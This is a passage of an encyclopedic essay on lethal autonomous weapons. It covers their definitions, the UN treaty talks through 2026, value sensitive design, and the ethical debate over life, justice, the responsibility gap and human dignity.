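# Universal human values in the debate on military AI, and their translation into design requirements for weapons

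## Autonomous weapons, values and design requirements

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have debated such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and all sides appeal to values they consider universal, chiefly dignity, life and justice. A diplomat can invoke dignity without specifying what it requires of a weapon, but engineers need specifics because someone has to set each threshold, timer and list of target types in the targeting program. Since the late 2010s, a fairly small group of philosophers and engineers has tried to turn such values into requirements that a manufacturer can build to and a reviewer can check. Others doubt that this is possible for a value like dignity, or for any value when the product is a weapon.

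### What makes a weapon autonomous

The person who activates an autonomous weapon decides beforehand what kind of target it may attack, and perhaps where and for how long. The weapon's sensors and software then compare what they detect with that description. According to an explainer by the Turkish news outlet Anews, the operator may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where.

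The usual definition of an autonomous weapon does not require artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it covers missile interception systems, anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar signals) and even landmines, all of which armies have had for decades.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon as long as a person, however far away, chooses the target and decides to fire. Software that only recommends targets also falls outside it. Such software may do much of the work of selection by sifting surveillance data and ranking possible targets, but a person still decides whether to attack.

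The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if it can proceed without further input, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. By this definition, a system that fires unless an operator stops it is autonomous, but one that must wait for approval is not. In practice, an officer who approves a long list of recommendations at a few seconds each may exercise less judgement than one who watches a single interceptor and can override it. Outsiders often cannot tell which arrangement was in force because, as Anews notes, public information does not always establish how far humans took part in a given attack.

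### Why the definitions differ

Most parties to the debate use wording close to the American one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, refers to weapons with autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Lundgren and Wood call this the standard view and contrast it with a demanding view, which requires a machine to do much more to count as autonomous. Their example is the British Ministry of Defence, which in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and stated in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The strict definition made this denial easy, and Lundgren and Wood think it was designed to do so. The ministry has since loosened its wording.

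A definition can also bias the argument against autonomous weapons. Some writers count a weapon as autonomous only if it keeps learning in the field. Such a weapon could rewrite its own program after testing, so it could almost certainly never pass the tests that armies require. Anyone who accepts this definition has therefore more or less conceded that autonomous weapons are impermissible before the moral argument starts.

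No general definition of autonomous weapons has won agreement, mainly because the definition would determine which weapons a treaty covers. A broad definition would include missile defences that many states already own and intend to keep, while a sufficiently narrow one would cover no weapon that any state now has.

Governments did, however, settle on a wording for the narrower term "lethal autonomous weapon system" in 2026. In October 2025, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still listed the definition among the main disagreements in the Group of Governmental Experts, where states discuss these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. Two months later the experts had provisional agreement. The group's working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), defines such a system as one or more weapons integrated with other technology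 that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening in any of those steps. A system still counts if a human operator set the parameters of the target, which rules out the argument that a person chose the target by describing it.

The final wording of September 2026, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, specifies engagement "in a way that results in loss of life". They object that these words exclude very little, because even a system built only to shoot down missiles can kill people when debris lands on a town.

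### From a value to a safety catch

In a primer on designing autonomous weapons around values, Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) borrows a deliberately loose definition of a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. This definition describes what people care about without endorsing it. A group may consider revenge important, but whether it should is a separate, moral question. Calling a value universal is a stronger claim, either that all people hold it or that all have reason to accept it.

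A norm is a rule, goal or limit that states what respecting a value requires in a particular kind of situation. A design requirement is a statement about a system or its use that is concrete enough for people to build to it and check whether it is met.

The value of safety is too abstract for a gunsmith to design a hunting rifle from it alone. A more specific norm is that the rifle must not fire unless the person holding it intends it to. From that norm the gunsmith can derive a requirement that an inspector can easily test, for instance that with the catch set to "safe", neither a pull on the trigger nor a fall from a stated height onto concrete may release the firing pin. Each step from value to norm to requirement is called specification, and designers often draw the steps as a values hierarchy, with the value at the top and the requirements at the bottom. Each step also adds details that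 the level above does not contain, such as the height of the fall.

Even after the norm is settled, designers still have choices to make, as Boshuijzen-van Burken shows with real firearms. On the M16 rifle, the safety is one position of a selector lever, separate from the trigger. On Glock and Walther pistols, it is built into the trigger, so one pull releases the safety and fires the shot. Both designs protect the user and bystanders by guarding against accidental discharge. The pistol is faster to fire because there is no lever to move first, and she observes that this may reduce safety for the person at whom it is pointed. The same feature can therefore make some people safer and others less safe. This matters for weapons of war because most of the moral argument about them concerns the people they are used against.

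### Value sensitive design

The best-known method for deliberately translating values into design requirements is value sensitive design, which the information scientist Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn began to develop for computer systems in the early 1990s. Its users combine three kinds of investigation, repeatedly revising each in light of the others.

The conceptual investigation covers what counts as a value in the case, whose values to include, how to handle trade-offs and whether any value overrides the rest. It also includes a list of stakeholders. Direct stakeholders, such as the operator of an autonomous weapon, interact with the technology. Indirect stakeholders are everyone else it affects, such as a family living beside the target, and designers tend to forget them.

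The empirical investigation concerns which values stakeholders hold and how they rank them when a design cannot serve them all. It usually relies on interviews, focus groups and ethnography. The technical investigation concerns the device itself. Designers look for features of an existing product that support or hinder a value, or work out how to build the value into a new one.

Usability matters too. Boshuijzen-van Burken repeats Friedman's example of a web browser that asks the user to accept or decline every cookie. The setting supports informed consent but is so tiresome that it is nearly unusable. A weapon that requires confirmation at every step could have the same problem.

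Boshuijzen-van Burken acknowledges obstacles specific to defence. Much weapons development is classified, which is hard to reconcile with a method that depends on consulting people. The dispute over what counts as "autonomous" can also affect who is consulted. If a design team decides early on that some use of a system is not autonomous, it may leave the people affected by that use off its list of stakeholders.

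### The dispute over value-neutrality

Value sensitive design rests on the claim that artefacts carry values, whether or not their makers intended it. The opposing view, the value-neutrality thesis, is that technology is neither good nor bad and that only its uses have moral value. Most people know it from the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". The thesis is plainly at least partly right, since the same rifle can arm a poacher and the ranger who arrests him, and it would be odd to blame the rifle for the poaching.

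The better counterexamples involve no misuse. Boshuijzen-van Burken discusses the video-call program Zoom, which lets users replace the room behind them with a picture. The feature serves equality for people whose surroundings would reveal their circumstances. But the software found the edge of a face by its contrast with the background, and some darker-skinned users reported that it hid them behind the picture, in some cases leaving only their eyes or teeth visible. The unfairness came from how a threshold was set, and she thinks values are especially tangible in thresholds, above all in how many false positives and false negatives a designer will tolerate. In a weapon, a false positive is a person or object that the system wrongly classifies as a target.

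A defender of neutrality can answer that people chose the threshold, so moral judgement should apply to their choice and not to the artefact. That answer seems sound as far as it goes, and the Zoom case does not refute it. But anyone who gives it has accepted nearly everything the method needs. If the designers' choices are open to moral judgement, there is reason to examine them before anybody uses the product, and an engineering team can leave it to philosophers to decide whether the value is "in" the machine. Examining these choices is more pressing for an autonomous weapon, because the designer has already made many of the decisions a soldier would have made on the spot, which brings the user's role closer to simply switching it on.

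A more fundamental disagreement is over whether autonomous weapons should be used at all. Boshuijzen-van Burken assumes that using weapons, including autonomous ones, is not evil in itself so long as it promotes justice and stays within the law, but she acknowledges that others contest this. Someone who thinks that no machine should ever select a human target will object to an autonomous weapon however well it is designed.

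### The rules that already apply

The existing law of war, also called international humanitarian law, covers autonomous weapons as it covers any other weapon. Three of its rules come up often in the debate.

- **Distinction:** attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** even against a lawful target, an attack is forbidden if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The test looks forward, to what the attacker could reasonably foresee, and the law gives no rate of exchange between the two quantities.
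- **Precautions in attack:** those who plan and carry out an attack must do what is feasible to spare civilians. They must verify the target, choose means and timing that reduce the harm, give warning where circumstances allow, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

In the vocabulary above, these are norms. They express the value of human life in wartime, but they would have to be made more specific before an engineer could test them.

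The Martens clause is vaguer but often more important in this debate. It is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899, and has reappeared in later treaties. Under the version in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, civilians and combatants not covered by a treaty rule remain protected by the principles of international law derived from established custom, "from the principles of humanity and ...". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself or only guides the interpretation of other rules. Either way, it gives shared human values a place in the law, which is why Boshuijzen-van Burken appeals to it when she argues for bringing society's values into weapons design.

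### Where international rules stand

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have mostly pursued one through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote, passed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The Assembly called on the convention's members to finish a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The experts finished the work and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of their chair's remarks to a later preparatory meeting. The report contains draft elements on matters such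 as human control but leaves open whether an eventual instrument would be legally binding.

The next vote took place on 29 October 2026 in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, on which every member state sits. The Mexican newspaper Excélsior reported in *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* that 163 states voted for a resolution urging negotiations and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. Nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

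The convention's members met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference from 16 to 20 November 2026, and ran over into the early hours of the 21st. Before the conference, three campaigning organisations had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding instrument.

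The conference gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the delegates settled on "develop" instead. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the task was to "elaborate" an instrument and called the mandate a "significant achievement". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down".

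These verdicts can be reconciled. Allowing the experts to write an instrument is progress, since until now they could only assemble elements of one. But the governments that refused the word "negotiate" can still refuse a binding protocol in 2028. Stop Killer Robots had already named the General Assembly as an alternative forum if consensus failed. A treaty negotiated there would not need the consent of the United States or Russia, but neither country would have to join it.

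## Which values are invoked, by whom and for what conclusion

Governments that refuse a binding treaty and campaigners who demand one both say they want to protect civilians. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that autonomous weapons would endanger more civilians, while the United States told the Geneva experts in 2018 that such weapons could endanger fewer. A list of the values people cite is therefore of little use without the conclusions they draw from each one.

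The parties tend to invoke different values. Religious leaders tend to appeal to dignity, and Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. Armed forces talk about security and bringing their own troops home. When the engineer Missy Cummings applied value sensitive design to the Tactical Tomahawk missile in 2006, she put human welfare first and treated distinction and proportionality as part of it. The scholars whose arguments come up most often include the roboticist Ronald Arkin and the philosopher Bradley Strawser, who see moral gains in taking soldiers off the battlefield, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who opposes autonomous weapons.

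Some international bodies have tried to state common ground. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits began in The Hague in 2023, and the February 2026 summit produced the text *Pathways to Action*. The Dutch government also launched a Global Commission on the subject (GC REAIM), which published its findings in *Responsible by Design* (2025).

| Value | Who cites it | What they conclude | What it would ask of a weapon |
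|---|---|---|---|
| Life (the case against) | Human Rights Watch, the ICRC | Ban or restrict, because machines will kill unlawfully or by mistake | Fewer wrongful deaths than the human alternative in the same conditions |
| Life (the case for) | Arkin, Strawser, the United States | Permit, and perhaps require, whatever kills fewer people | The same evidence, plus proof that no safer means would do the job |
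| Human dignity | Pope Francis, the ICRC, campaigners | No machine should choose to kill a person, however accurate it is | Perhaps that it never target people |
| Justice as fair risk | Critics of "riskless" war | Troops should not gain safety at civilians' expense | Thresholds that count danger to bystanders |
| Justice as freedom from bias | NATO, the US defence department, REAIM | Permit after testing | Similar false positive rates across groups of people |
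| Justice as just cause | Just war theorists, campaigners | Cheap, bloodless war is too easy to start | Nothing that an engineer can build in |
| Justice as redress | Human Rights Watch | Victims need someone who must answer to them | Records that survive the attack |
| Responsibility | Sparrow, nearly all governments | Sparrow: do not use. Governments: keep a person answerable | A named commander who understands the system |
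| Security | Armed forces, and their critics | Build them before rivals do, or prevent an arms race | Resistance to jamming, capture and accidental escalation |
| Military honour | Some soldiers and military ethicists | Killing should remain a human act | The ability to recognise surrender |
| Trust | Defence ministries | Field systems that soldiers will rely on | Tested and clearly stated limits |
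| Environment | Some scholars, treaty law | Limit lasting damage | Limits on munitions, and units that disarm themselves |

### Life

Opponents who appeal to the value of life begin with the principle of distinction between fighters and civilians. In many wars the fighters wear no uniform, so telling them from civilians depends on what a person is doing and why. Software classifies people by how they look and move, and opponents expect it to get such cases wrong more often than a soldier would. Human Rights Watch added that machines lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from shooting someone he could lawfully kill.

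This argument holds only if an autonomous weapon would wrongfully kill more people than whatever it replaces, in the places where armies would use it. Showing that it would sometimes kill a farmer is not enough, because soldiers do that too. For some weapons the premise is almost certainly false. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, told a Red Cross conference that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour, and gave as her example the Close-In Weapon System, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. For a drone that hunts people in a town, the premise is plausible, but armies do not publish the comparisons that would settle it.

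Opponents can also argue against autonomous weapons without claiming that machines are less accurate. Every copy of a program shares its faults, so a mistake that one soldier would make once may recur across a whole fleet before anyone notices. Cheap weapons also encourage more attacks, so a lower error rate per attack does not by itself mean fewer deaths. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a piloted drone kills one civilian in every ten attacks, and that an autonomous one kills one in every twenty but is so cheap that the army attacks three times as often. A hundred piloted attacks would then kill ten civilians, while three hundred autonomous ones would kill fifteen.

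Arkin begins with how badly people behave in war. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating non-combatants and fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. A robot has no life to lose, so its designers can make it hold fire in a doubtful case where a frightened soldier would shoot, and it does not avenge a dead comrade. Without claiming that robots would be perfect, Arkin argues that they might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do, and that armies might then have a duty to use them. He has also supported a moratorium until they can.

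Arkin assumes that engineers can build a weapon that behaves more lawfully than the human alternative, but the strength of his case depends heavily on which alternative he means. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, opens his case for human judgement with a 27-hour firefight that his Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009. Arkin would presumably take the title as evidence for his own side. But a drone pilot thousands of miles away is not afraid for her life, so remote control already provides much of what Arkin hopes to gain by removing fear. An autonomous weapon would therefore have to behave more lawfully than a remote pilot, which is harder than behaving more lawfully than an exhausted infantryman.

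Not all wrongful deaths come from fear or anger. Conroy accepts that autonomous weapons could comply with the law better than people and thinks the obstacle is that states invest too little in the means of control. She also observes that people meticulously planned some of the most shocking harms to civilians in current wars, using AI that followed their instructions exactly. A weapon that followed instructions more reliably would not have prevented those harms and might have made them easier to commit, since a soldier can refuse an order.

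In a 2010 paper, Strawser argued that nobody should order a subordinate to take a potentially lethal risk unless it helps achieve some good that safer means cannot. On this view, it is wrong to send a person to defuse a bomb if a robot can do it as well. By the same reasoning, an army fighting for a just cause must use unmanned aircraft instead of risking its pilots if the aircraft do the job equally well.

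People often cite Strawser's argument in support of autonomous weapons, but he was defending remotely piloted ones, and in 2015 he co-authored a paper that raised moral objections to autonomous weapons. The argument is weaker for autonomous weapons because a remote pilot is already safe. Autonomy protects additional soldiers only where remote control fails, for instance where the enemy jams the radio link and the army would otherwise have to send people. In those cases the argument has some force, provided that the machine is no worse at sparing civilians, so the dispute again depends on Arkin's premise.

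So the value of life can justify neither a ban on all autonomous weapons nor a general duty to use them. It supports comparing each weapon, in each place it would be used, with the best available alternative. Present evidence favours autonomy for shooting down missiles at sea, but its advantage is unproven for attacking people among civilians.

### Justice

People use "justice" for at least four different things in this debate, and a weapon could satisfy one while violating another.

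One value invoked is the fair distribution of risk. The legal scholar Paul Kahn argued in 2002 that soldiers may kill each other only because each side puts the other at risk, and that a war without risk to one side begins to resemble policing, where force is permissible only against the guilty. Strawser answers that soldiers on the just side have no duty to give their enemies a fair chance. That seems right between combatants, but it does not settle what soldiers owe to bystanders. Designers who set a sentry gun to fire at a greater distance make the guards behind it safer, but not the shepherds in front of it. Wealth also matters. Conroy expects more of rich armed forces because they control the data networks their weapons depend on, while poorer ones use whatever their allies or commercial suppliers provide.

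Justice can also mean freedom from bias in target recognition. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men and for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. Those programs were not weapons, and better training data can shrink such gaps. But a target recognition system trained mostly on images from one country could have the same fault in another, and a good average would hide it. Testers would have to measure the false positive rate separately for each population where the weapon might be used. Equal rates are not sufficient, because a system that mistakes civilians for fighters equally often in every population can still be unlawful.

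Just cause is a matter for the government that goes to war, and no sensor can detect it. An aggressor could use a weapon that complies perfectly with distinction and proportionality and still be fighting an unjust war. Campaigners worry that governments will start more wars once fewer of their own soldiers die in them. The fear is reasonable, but it rests on an empirical premise about governments, and it applies equally to cruise missiles and body armour. Losing fewer soldiers would also make it easier to intervene against a massacre. If the worry is sound, it should be addressed through parliaments and treaties.

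Finally, a family whose house an autonomous weapon has destroyed may want redress in the form of an explanation, an apology and money. Additional Protocol I already makes a state liable for violations by its armed forces, so the family need not identify a guilty individual. It does have to show that there was a violation, and it is legally entitled to nothing if a lawful attack killed civilians incidentally. Logs matter more for this purpose than anything in the targeting software. REAIM calls for audit trails, incident reporting and digital forensics, and engineers can design systems to meet all three, but the family may never see the logs if they are classified.

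### The responsibility gap

Compensation from a state does not settle who, if anyone, is personally to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised this problem in 2004 for learning machines in general. He argued that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If the machine keeps learning while in use, it acquires behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. Nobody then has enough control over the machine to be fairly blamed for what it does.

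Sparrow applied the point to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. If the programmers warned that the system could choose badly, it seems unfair to blame them for a risk the army accepted. The commander ordered the mission but did not control the choice of target if the aircraft really made that choice itself. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow added the moral premise that it is wrong to wage war by means that leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause, and concluded that armies may not use such weapons. He compared them to child soldiers, who act for themselves but cannot bear full responsibility for what they do.

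One reply is that armies do not want weapons that keep learning in the field, as Matthias's machine does. This narrows the responsibility gap but does not close it, because a fixed neural network can still behave in ways nobody expected when its input is unlike its training data.

The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could volunteer in advance to answer for whatever a weapon does. A US Senate bill goes partway toward this by defining a "designated commander", the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. REAIM also says that people and states, never algorithms, bear responsibility.

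Such rules ensure that a named person is responsible, but Sparrow objected that blaming that person might be unfair, and no rule can make it fair. GC REAIM requires that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators", who may have the least influence over how the weapon behaves. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Fairness would require at least that the responsible person knows the weapon's limits and can refuse to use it.

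The most fundamental reply to Sparrow, made by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller in 2016, rejects his moral premise. They argued that we already accept some deaths for which nobody is to blame. If a freak storm brings down a bridge that engineers built to a sensible safety standard, there may be no culprit. They think the same could hold for autonomous weapons if regulators set a strict enough tolerance for failure and everyone kept to it. Anyone who rejects this must be willing to accept more deaths so that someone can be blamed.

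In most realistic cases, the responsibility gap looks smaller than Sparrow feared. A commander who releases a weapon outside the conditions it was tested in is reckless, and can be blamed in the ordinary sense. Criminal law may not cover him, since war crimes usually require intent or recklessness and mere carelessness often goes unpunished. The gap remains when everyone did their job and the weapon still killed the wrong people. That resembles a malfunction, and whether it is intolerable depends on whether responsibility matters in itself or mainly because it makes people careful.

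### Security, honour, trust and the environment

Defence ministries appeal mainly to security, and usually add that rivals will build these weapons anyway. When the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he spoke of the pace of war and the spread of cheap, precise strikes, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Critics also cite security, fearing an arms race or a war that machines start by accident. REAIM lists miscalculation, loss of control and escalation among the risks. Everyone wants security, but one country's security can endanger another, so this value is universal only in a thin sense.

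Military honour appears mostly in writing by and for soldiers. Some military ethicists hold that killing is honourable only for someone who puts himself at risk or at least makes the decision himself. People made similar complaints about the crossbow and the submarine, but militaries kept using both. The duty to spare an enemy who surrenders is a more useful part of honour. The law also imposes this duty, and a designer could turn it into a test.

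Trust matters to commanders because soldiers will not use equipment they distrust. The environment comes up least often. Additional Protocol I forbids methods of war that cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. Autonomous weapons raise few environmental issues of their own, apart from the lost and unexploded units they leave behind.

### Ends, means and items that are not values

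People value life, dignity and justice for their own sake, and value reliability and traceability because they help protect these. An engineer who loses sight of this can build a weapon that is fully traceable and still enables a massacre.

Trust is valuable only when the system deserves it. A soldier who trusts a bad target classifier is more dangerous than one who doubts it, which is presumably why GC REAIM uses the term "warranted trust". The Pentagon has also seen trust as a way to overcome hesitancy and so speed up the adoption of AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a 2022 departmental plan with this aim. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University makes a similar case in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026),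 where he equates responsible AI with AI that works in operations. This is a good way to persuade a general, but it weakens the case for any ethical safeguard that slows things down.

Some lists include items that are not values. Researchers who surveyed staff at the Dutch defence ministry asked about blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety. Anxiety is a feeling. People who are anxious about autonomous weapons do not consider anxiety important in life; they feel it because something else is at stake, perhaps safety or dignity. Expectations and support are attitudes to the weapon, and harm is the opposite of a value. The difference matters in practice because a manufacturer could reduce anxiety by making a drone look friendlier or by keeping it secret.

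### The principles that governments have stated

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles in February 2020, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" means the department takes steps to minimise unintended bias. "Governable" means people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's 2021 list is similar: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation.

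Nearly all of these are properties of a well-run system. Neither list names life or dignity, and an army could satisfy most of either list with a weapon its opponents consider monstrous. GC REAIM comes closer to the values campaigners cite. Its first guiding principle is compliance with international law to preserve human life and peace "for present and future generations". The other two principles concern human agency, responsibility and the training and institutions that support them. The commission's summary mentions upholding dignity, but the three numbered principles do not.

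The REAIM text of February 2026 took note of the commission's work and adopted its idea of building responsibility in from the start. It calls for human judgement, legal reviews and attention to bias, but does not mention dignity. It also claims that military AI can improve the protection of civilians and reduce the danger to personnel, a diplomatic version of Arkin's and Strawser's argument. All these documents appeal to law, human responsibility and testing. Officials most often leave out dignity, the value that opponents stress most.

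### Which principles are still in force

None of these documents is a treaty. The commission only advises, and the REAIM summit text "invites" states and companies to act. NATO reaffirmed its principles when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024.

The American position is less clear. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the defence department, issued a strategy in which Hegseth redefined "Responsible AI". The strategy requires models to be free of ideological "tuning" and contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", which would prevent suppliers from imposing ethical limits stricter than the law. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy neither mentions nor withdraws the 2020 principles, and nine months later GAO still described them as the basis of the department's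 approach.

The five principles formally remain in force. "Equitable" may be the most vulnerable, because Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with a strategy that condemns "social ideology". The principle can sensibly be read as compatible with the strategy, since a target classifier that fails on one population is inaccurate. The strategy also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which could include the five principles because they rest on a memorandum.

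The principles' effect on actual weapons is doubtful. In 2021 the department issued six "tenets" for putting them into practice. GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets were "a memo, right, at the end of the day". Ten projects out of 378 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the office in charge had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished in April.

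The principles have had a firmer basis for autonomous weapons, because the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires systems with AI to be consistent with them. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and it is unclear whether the department has issued one. The memorandum calls for AI to be reliable and controllable, and holds commanders personally accountable. According to the summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), however, the duties they must answer for concern censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, but not civilian deaths.

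The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, states that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems but that relying on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines to deal with these dilemmas but does not supply any. Congress could give some rules a firmer basis than a memorandum by putting them in a statute, which the Barrier Removal Board would have no power to waive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step in July.

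## Human dignity and what it would require of a weapon

Unlike most objections to autonomous weapons, the objection from dignity would not weaken if the weapons improved, so campaigners value it and engineers struggle with it. The South African lawyer Christof Heyns brought it before the United Nations in 2013, when he was its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he asked whether machines can choose targets as lawfully as people do and, separately, whether they should have the power to kill people even if they can. He thought they should not, even if autonomous weapons would save many lives.

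### What people mean by dignity

Immanuel Kant held that persons, unlike things that have a price, have an inner worth that no price can express. He called this worth dignity and traced it to our capacity to govern our actions by moral principles. It follows that people must treat one another as ends and never merely as means. *Non-conscious on conscious violence* (Haiden, 2025) mentions a German case that shows how strict this requirement can be. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the armed forces may not shoot down a hijacked airliner, even to save people on the ground, because that would use the passengers as a means of protecting others. A human would have given the order to fire, so a human decision is not always enough to respect dignity in this sense.

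If this worth is inviolable, no weapon can take it away. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda, Ausín and colleagues, 2025) suggests a charitable reading, in which people who say that an attack violated someone's dignity probably mean that the attacker treated her as if she had none.

Lawyers more often use "dignity" for a status that all human beings hold and that grounds their rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights refers to inherent dignity in this sense, and Human Rights Watch says that dignity underlies all human rights. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks the idea grew out of noble rank, and that modern societies try to give everyone the respect once reserved for aristocrats. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights also makes dignity a right of its own. Heyns built on the charter, whose oversight commission interprets the right to life as a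 right to a "dignified life".

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher wants to define dignity more narrowly. He complains that people call every immoral act a violation of dignity, and that they ascribe dignity to the human species when only individuals have it. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2019) presents Birnbacher's tentative list of what dignity guarantees, which includes a minimum of freedom, help in severe need, a bearable quality of life, and protection from severe humiliation and from being used merely as a means. Under this definition, anyone who alleges a violation has to say which right the attacker violated and whose right it was.

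Dignity can also belong to the person who kills, or to the society in whose name he does it. In this sense, people have dignity because they make moral choices and answer for them. Heyns feared that they would lose that dignity if they let a machine decide whether to kill.

### The argument, premise by premise

Opponents of autonomous weapons word the argument differently, but it can be reconstructed like this:

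1. A person keeps her dignity even when the law of war allows an enemy to kill her.
2. An attacker respects her dignity only if someone who understands the value of her life judges that it is necessary to take it.
3. No machine understands the value of a life.
4. When an autonomous weapon selects her as a target, no human being has made that judgement about her.
5. So an autonomous weapon that kills her violates her dignity, however accurate it is.

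Few people dispute that soldiers have human dignity. The law of war permits killing enemy soldiers but forbids torturing them, and it protects the bodies of the dead. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, stress that soldiers have dignity because campaigners talk mostly about civilians, and this focus suggests that machines are free to kill soldiers.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise, which the philosopher Peter Asaro defended in 2012 on legal grounds. He argued that the rules of war need interpretation and so presuppose human combatants. He also argued that people have no authority to kill without applying their minds, so they cannot delegate such authority to a machine. Heyns compared autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty. Many human rights lawyers think a legislature violates the right to life if it orders judges in advance to sentence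 to death everyone who meets certain criteria, because nobody then considers the individual case. Someone who programs an autonomous weapon also decides in advance, and in the abstract, who will die.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a court punishes a person for what she did, whereas the law of war lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers because of the side they belong to. Heyns himself noted that commanders need not identify particular individuals who pose an immediate threat. An infantryman who fires at someone in enemy uniform 300 metres away rarely considers that person's individual case either.

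Two further ideas support the second premise. Rosert and Sauer say that the victim becomes a "data point" for a machine with no conception of what it means to kill. Others compare an autonomous weapon to a mousetrap, which kills anything that has certain characteristics and behaves in a certain way.

The other idea is that the victim of an autonomous weapon has nobody to appeal to. Heyns told of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a crippled American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. According to Heyns, an attack by a human has to pass two tests, whether the killing is lawful and whether it is really necessary in this case, while an attack by an autonomous weapon has to pass only the first.

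Haiden thinks the third premise is really about consciousness. Even a robot that behaved as well as Arkin hopes would feel nothing, and it could not appreciate that the person in front of it has her own point of view. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, similarly object that these weapons have no conception of the people they target as subjects. Hardly anyone would claim that today's weapons are conscious, so the premise seems to hold for now.

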